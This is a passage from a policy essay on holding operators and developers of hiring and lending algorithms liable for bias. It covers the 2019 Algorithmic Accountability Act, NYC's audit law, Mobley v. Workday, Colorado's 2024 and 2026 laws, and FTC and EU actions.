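Logue's article is more careful than The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur*, which presented him as favouring this approach in general. He thought the case was relatively strong for sophisticated companies that know more about their risks than the government does and can pay for the harm. He thought it was weaker for the owners of a small roadside hotel, who may not understand what could happen without sprinklers. Many employers that buy hiring software are probably closer to the hotel owners. Logue also accepted Galle's point that executives may ignore a penalty likely to come after they have left, and suggested compulsory liability insurance as a possible solution. He wrote that the best approach in many situations may include rules that apply before harm occurs as well as after.

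New and Castro's version also gives up part of the advantage Logue described, which is that a regulator only has to measure the harm if the penalty simply equals it. Under their flowchart, the regulator also has to decide whether the operator's controls were sufficient, so it needs to know what good controls are. O'Shaughnessy found no widely accepted practices for using and documenting explanations of algorithms, which makes it hard for an expert witness to say that a developer fell short of professional norms. Where other controls also lack an agreed standard, a careless operator could argue that no one can show it fell short. The penalty scheme would work much better if regulators published guidance before harm occurred.

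### Should developers share the blame?

At the launch on May 22, 2018, Turner Lee agreed that operators should answer for their algorithms. But she argued that developers should have some responsibility for keeping their systems free of bias, as New recounts in *Event Recap*. Bad training data and developers' own implicit biases can make a product harmful before any operator sees it. She thought more diverse development teams would be better at detecting and removing bias.

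New and Castro answered that demand from operators would discipline developers, and Stapp agreed that operators should bear the main liability. But a small buyer often can't tell whether a product's controls are any good. Suppose an employer gets 20 applicants from each of two groups, and its software advances six from one and four from the other. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, below the four-fifths guideline, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. If 700 employers with similar numbers use the same product, its developer could compare 14,000 applicants from each group and would have a very good idea whether something was wrong. Penalising the employers one at a time would be a slow way to influence the developer, which could have found the problem first.

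Turner Lee asked only for shared responsibility, which is easier to defend than shifting all of it to developers, because a developer cannot foresee every use of its product and an employer may add zip codes itself. American courts have since begun to consider when a developer is liable.

### The 2019 bill

In April 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required many companies to look for problems before anyone complained. *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (MacCarthy, 2019) explains that the FTC would have had two years to write rules requiring companies to assess their "high-risk" automated decision systems for accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. Companies would have had to assess new systems before using them, and existing ones as often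 as the FTC thought necessary. They would also have had to consult outside auditors and experts where reasonably possible, and "reasonably address" what the assessments found. They would not have had to disclose source code or explain how their models worked.

MacCarthy thought the bill mostly targeted practices on the edge of discrimination law or outside it, such as showing advertisements for high-paying jobs less often to women. The FTC could have decided that the only reasonable response was to give men and women about the same chance of seeing these advertisements. The bill could therefore have covered New and Castro's hypothetical jobs board with its skewed advertising.

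MacCarthy also describes an experiment at Amazon, which trained software on past hiring data to pick out promising engineers. The company tested the results and found that the software disproportionately rejected women. It fixed some of the causes but could not fix others, so it abandoned that attempt. This is good evidence that testing can prevent harm, but Amazon ran its tests without the bill. It already faced legal risk under sex discrimination law, so the case also supports New and Castro's view that the prospect of liability can lead a company to check its own software.

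In *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, published in The New York Times, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst supported the bill as "a good start" but worried that it might not be robust enough to hold technology companies accountable. They explained that designers choose the training data, the question the algorithm answers and how its predictions are used, and that each choice can introduce discrimination. Metcalf and colleagues report that Selbst later warned that companies' incentives could undermine rules that depend on their good faith.

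Metcalf and colleagues wanted the public to be able to read impact assessments and challenge them in court. New and Castro's proposal gives the public no comparable role. Metcalf and colleagues modeled theirs on environmental law, under which opponents of a project can argue that an assessment ignored an important effect or measured it badly. American federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, which is difficult when the harm is spread across many people or has not yet appeared.

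New replied to the bill in September 2019 in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*. He preferred that Congress study the subject for longer, but he also set out how to improve the bill.

| | The 2019 bill | New's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | High-risk automated decisions, broadly defined | Ideally all high-risk decisions, including those people make, with a narrower definition of high risk |
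| Companies covered | Those with over $50 million in revenue or data on at least 1 million people or devices, and all data brokers | Smaller companies too |
| Assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary, following FTC guidelines |
| Publication | The company decides | The company publishes general information and removes trade secrets |
| Enforcement | The FTC can act if a company fails to comply | A company with a good assessment gets a presumption of no ill intent and perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix the harm |

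Some of New's objections were practical. Companies update software constantly, and he did not think they could repeat an assessment for every minor change. He also pointed out that a clothing shop would count as running a high-risk system if it recorded customers' gender to decide how much floor space to give each range.

New went further than the bill's sponsors in calling for impact assessments to be published. He expected organisations such as Consumer Reports to read them and advise consumers, which would put competitive pressure on companies to reduce risk. This reasoning implies that the market needs public information to correct bad algorithms, so New conceded much of what supporters of disclosure had been saying. By this point, New and the bill's supporters agreed that impact assessments were useful and that the FTC should set standards for them.

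They still disagreed about whether a company could choose to skip the assessment. Under New's plan, a company that does so loses only the safe harbor, which would have reduced its liability. That protection is worth no more than the expected penalty it removes, which was $100,000 in the earlier example, so a company would still turn down an assessment that cost $150,000. Like the original flowchart, New's plan therefore works only if detection is likely or penalties are very large.

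In 2018 Stapp had suggested another approach, which he called a work in progress. The precautions would depend on the importance of the decision and the complexity of the algorithm. Unimportant decisions would probably need no new rules. For an important decision by a simple algorithm, an explanation might be valuable. For an important decision by a complex one, Stapp thought it might be necessary to mandate confidence measures, proof of procedural regularity or error analysis. New and Castro had recommended the same controls, but mainly as evidence an operator could cite after harm had occurred. Stapp's approach would add no rules for dating apps, but it could require a lender with a complex model to measure its errors before the model had hurt anyone.

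### Critics who distrust audits

Some critics of the technology industry think audits are a poor remedy too. The AI Now Institute, whose researchers had proposed impact assessments for public agencies in 2018, later argued that audits risk entrenching the power of large companies and diverting attention from stronger limits on what they do. It still valued the work of journalists and independent researchers, including the Gender Shades audit of facial analysis, but was much more doubtful about audits that companies conduct or pay for.

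Algorithmic audits lacked agreed standards. If nobody has defined the harm, a company or its auditor can limit an audit to the issues that threaten the company least. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because the harms were too diffuse for any simple template. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others had released their own auditing tools or frameworks, which put the industry in a position to shape the standards that others would apply to it.

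AI Now also objected that audits and data-access rules can leave researchers and affected communities to find harm, though they have far less money than the companies. A company may also control who gets the data. In 2021, for instance, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem with audits in FTC settlements. A company can point to its expensive audits and compliance staff without fixing the cause of the harm. Cohen and colleagues would rather let agencies charge the executives responsible and order companies to redesign harmful products. New's safe harbor could have the same weakness if the FTC accepted assessments that looked thorough but changed little.

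AI Now preferred firm prohibitions to procedures. It quoted the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who asked whether a system would be just even if it performed its task perfectly. Checking an algorithm for errors does not answer that question, whether the check is voluntary or required by law. AI Now was more positive about narrow inspections by regulators enforcing a clear legal standard, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago. In this respect it was closer to New and Castro, who also wanted existing regulators to enforce specific laws, than to supporters of a general audit requirement.

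It is hard to show that audits have displaced stronger limits, because legislatures might have rejected those limits anyway. AI Now acknowledges that procedural rules are easier to pass because companies object to them less. A legislature considering a ban also needs evidence of harm, and independent audits have supplied some of the best evidence.

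## How have penalties and disclosure rules worked since 2018?

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers commission bias audits of commercial hiring software and publish the results. Nobody has put New and Castro's full plan into practice, so the evidence on penalties comes from individual cases and from laws that share parts of it.

### New York City's audit law

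Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare the results by race and sex every year. The employer must post the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no passing score, so an employer whose audit showed that the software selected one group at 60% of the rate of the most-selected group could publish the audit and keep using the software without violating this law.

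In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The 373 employers that didn't post an audit may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so two companies could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. The share of employers that posted a required audit could therefore be anywhere from under 5 percent, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100 percent, if only the 18 that posted audits did.

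Some employers may not have heard of the law, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Others may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and withheld it. They had a financial reason to withhold it, because a year-long violation would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination suit could cost much more. Publishing a bad audit gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and no federal body had offered a safe harbor to employers who published. This is a point in favour of New's 2019 suggestion that companies with good published assessments should get some protection.

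Nearly all the audits the students found reported a ratio above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. If 40 employers commissioned audits and the 20 with ratios below 0.8 published nothing, the public would see only the 20 audits with ratios of 0.8 or higher.

Weak enforcement was part of the problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city correctly routed only three of the auditors'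 12 test calls.

The auditors' count suggests that lawful discretion does not explain all the missing audits. It does not show how many employers evaded the law on purpose, because some may not have known about it. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* from DCI Consulting, a firm that performs the audits the law requires. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that the law was still in effect in August 2026. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

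Local Law 144 is good evidence against relying on disclosure alone. Its failures came from letting employers decide whether the law applied to them and from a regulator that depended on complaints. Even allowing for the misrouted calls, two complaints in two years is very few for a city of more than eight million people. Most of New and Castro's objections to disclosure don't explain these failures, because nobody had to publish source code, and trade secrets, gaming and lost accuracy had little to do with what went wrong. Depending on complaints would be a problem for New and Castro's plan too, because their regulator also waits for somebody to establish an injury.

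### The federal retreat

For a while, federal agencies seemed to be moving towards what New and Castro had recommended. In April 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the FTC said in a joint statement that existing laws apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The EEOC settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias that year. But as *Null Compliance* points out, the software in that case automatically rejected all older applicants. Such a rule is much easier to recognise as discrimination than a gap caused by zip codes.

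On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring algorithms also disappeared. The CFPB, which oversees consumer lending, lost much of its capacity to investigate. In 2025, the administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, and in July Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half.

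The agencies stopped bringing this kind of case before there were enough of them to measure whether penalties deter careless operators. Their retreat does show how much the plan depends on regulators wanting to enforce the law. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, because the order could not repeal the Civil Rights Act. But under New and Castro's scheme, nobody else can impose the penalty if the regulator loses interest.

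### A penalty from a state

Some states continued to bring such cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender whose models helped decide who got a loan and on what terms. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to mitigate the risk of harm to non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, one input at issue was the cohort default rate, the rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Using it makes an applicant's score depend partly on how other people repaid their loans.

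Besides paying the state, Earnest had to change its practices and report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement with Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). It also had to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

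This is about as close as a real case has come to New and Castro's flowchart. An existing enforcer applied existing law to an operator, and the complaint was largely about missing controls. The case shows that the procedure can work without a special AI statute or a new agency. It is much weaker evidence about deterrence, because nobody can tell whether $2.5 million was enough to make other lenders test their models without an estimate of the harm or of how many similar lenders were never investigated. The case also rested on disparate impact, the theory that federal agencies had just been told to abandon.

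### Mobley v. Workday

The most important case about developers was brought by a job seeker rather than a regulator. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened candidates with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

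In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California let the main claims proceed. It decided that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But the court found that Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent", because they had given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates and advancing others, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). This theory does not make every developer liable, since a company that only sells employers a spreadsheet, for example, does not take over that job.

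In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to represent applicants aged 40 or older who were turned down through Workday's platform and who choose to join the age claim. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and cited two appeals courts that had agreed, as HR Dive reports. Judge Lin rejected the argument, and Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

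Mobley's case suggests why market pressure on developers may not be enough. He could see a pattern because he encountered the same developer's product more than 100 times, but a person who applies to one employer sees only one rejection. A lawsuit is a slow way to find out what caused the pattern. The main question is still open almost four years after he sued.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 Act would have been the best American test of the critics' approach, but the state repealed it before it took effect. It would have required operators and developers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and operators to assess high-risk systems before using them. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, so there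 is no evidence from the 2024 Act about whether compulsory assessments work.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The table is based on the bill's text and, for the 2024 Act, on Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

| | 2024 Act (repealed) | SB 26-189 | New and Castro |
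|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Existing discrimination law | Existing law |
| Before use | Impact assessment, risk-management policy, notice | Notice | Operator chooses its controls |
| After a bad outcome | Explanation, chance to correct data | Description of the tool's role, chance to correct data, human review where commercially reasonable | Operator finds and corrects harm |
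| Developers | Duty to avoid discrimination, detailed documentation | Shorter documentation, a share of the fault | Liable only if they also operate the system |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general for the new duties; existing discrimination suits continue | Sectoral regulators |

SB 26-189 is much closer to New and Castro's position than the 2024 Act was. It relies on existing discrimination law, protects trade secrets, and lets a lender use its federal credit notice if it also covers what Colorado requires. Insurers and health-care providers largely stay under their own rules. An operator that breaks the new law usually gets 60 days to fix the violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

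But New and Castro would probably dislike the notices. An employer in Colorado will have to describe the software's role to a rejected applicant, but will owe no such notice if a manager rejected the application without software. New and Castro objected to this double standard in 2018. The law also gives operators little credit for good controls. Following its rules is no defence to a discrimination claim, although a court may reduce a penalty if the company fixed the violation within 60 days. A 2026 Connecticut law is closer to New and Castro's position on this point, because it lets courts treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment cases.

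Colorado sided with Turner Lee on developers' liability. If an employer uses a hiring tool as its developer intended and the result is unlawful discrimination, a court will divide the fault between them. A developer found 60 percent at fault for $100,000 of damages would generally owe $60,000. It would owe nothing under this provision if the employer had used the tool in a way the developer never intended or marketed. Neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

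EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objected that legislators had removed the duty of care, the assessments, the risk programmes and reports to the attorney general, and had exempted many industries likely to use these tools. It also noted that individuals cannot sue under the new law. The loss of the assessments is probably the most serious of these problems. The notices will at least tell applicants that software was involved, but a human reviewer who reconsiders one application may never notice that the software rejects one group more often than another.

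The law also exempts advertising, so it would not cover New and Castro's hypothetical jobs board. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can use its other staff too, but the money buys little of the expertise that New and Castro had asked legislators to fund.

The department published revised draft rules in October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let operators keep avoiding responsibility.

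Colorado's law defines a covered tool more broadly than New York's, which left much to employers. A tool is covered if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision, even when other factors weigh more. The attorney general can also write presumptions about when a tool meets this test, which would leave employers less room to exempt themselves.

### The FTC turns against Colorado

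New and Castro had cited the FTC as a model of sensible enforcement. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. The agency said a state law that pushes companies to do so is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", and named Colorado.

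In the statement, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado had replaced its first law but raises many of the same concerns about the second. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC objects that developers could be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. That objection goes well beyond audits or paperwork. New and Castro's test depends on whether an operator corrected harmful outcomes, and correcting them usually means changing what the software produces. An employer that removes zip codes from its hiring tool has changed the output, but it is hard to see how this deceives anyone if the employer discloses the change.

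EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency had not shown how obeying a state law deceives consumers and lacks the authority to override such laws. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* made a similar argument, and added that Colorado's new law measures AI systems against existing civil rights law. The FTC's proposed statement does not repeal the Colorado law, and on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on January 1. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in the spring that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to fix violations in time, which should provide some of the figures now missing.

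### The White House and the European Union

The White House agreed with New and Castro on one question in March 2026, when it asked Congress to rely on existing agencies with expertise in their fields rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. The request shows that the idea has political support, but not that it works. The same administration had told some of those agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact cases, which removed one of their main legal grounds for penalising a biased algorithm.

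The European Union has gone further on liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from defects without proof of fault. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules make it easier for victims to prove their case and put the main burden on developers rather than operators. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself, so it could help a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car but not an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.
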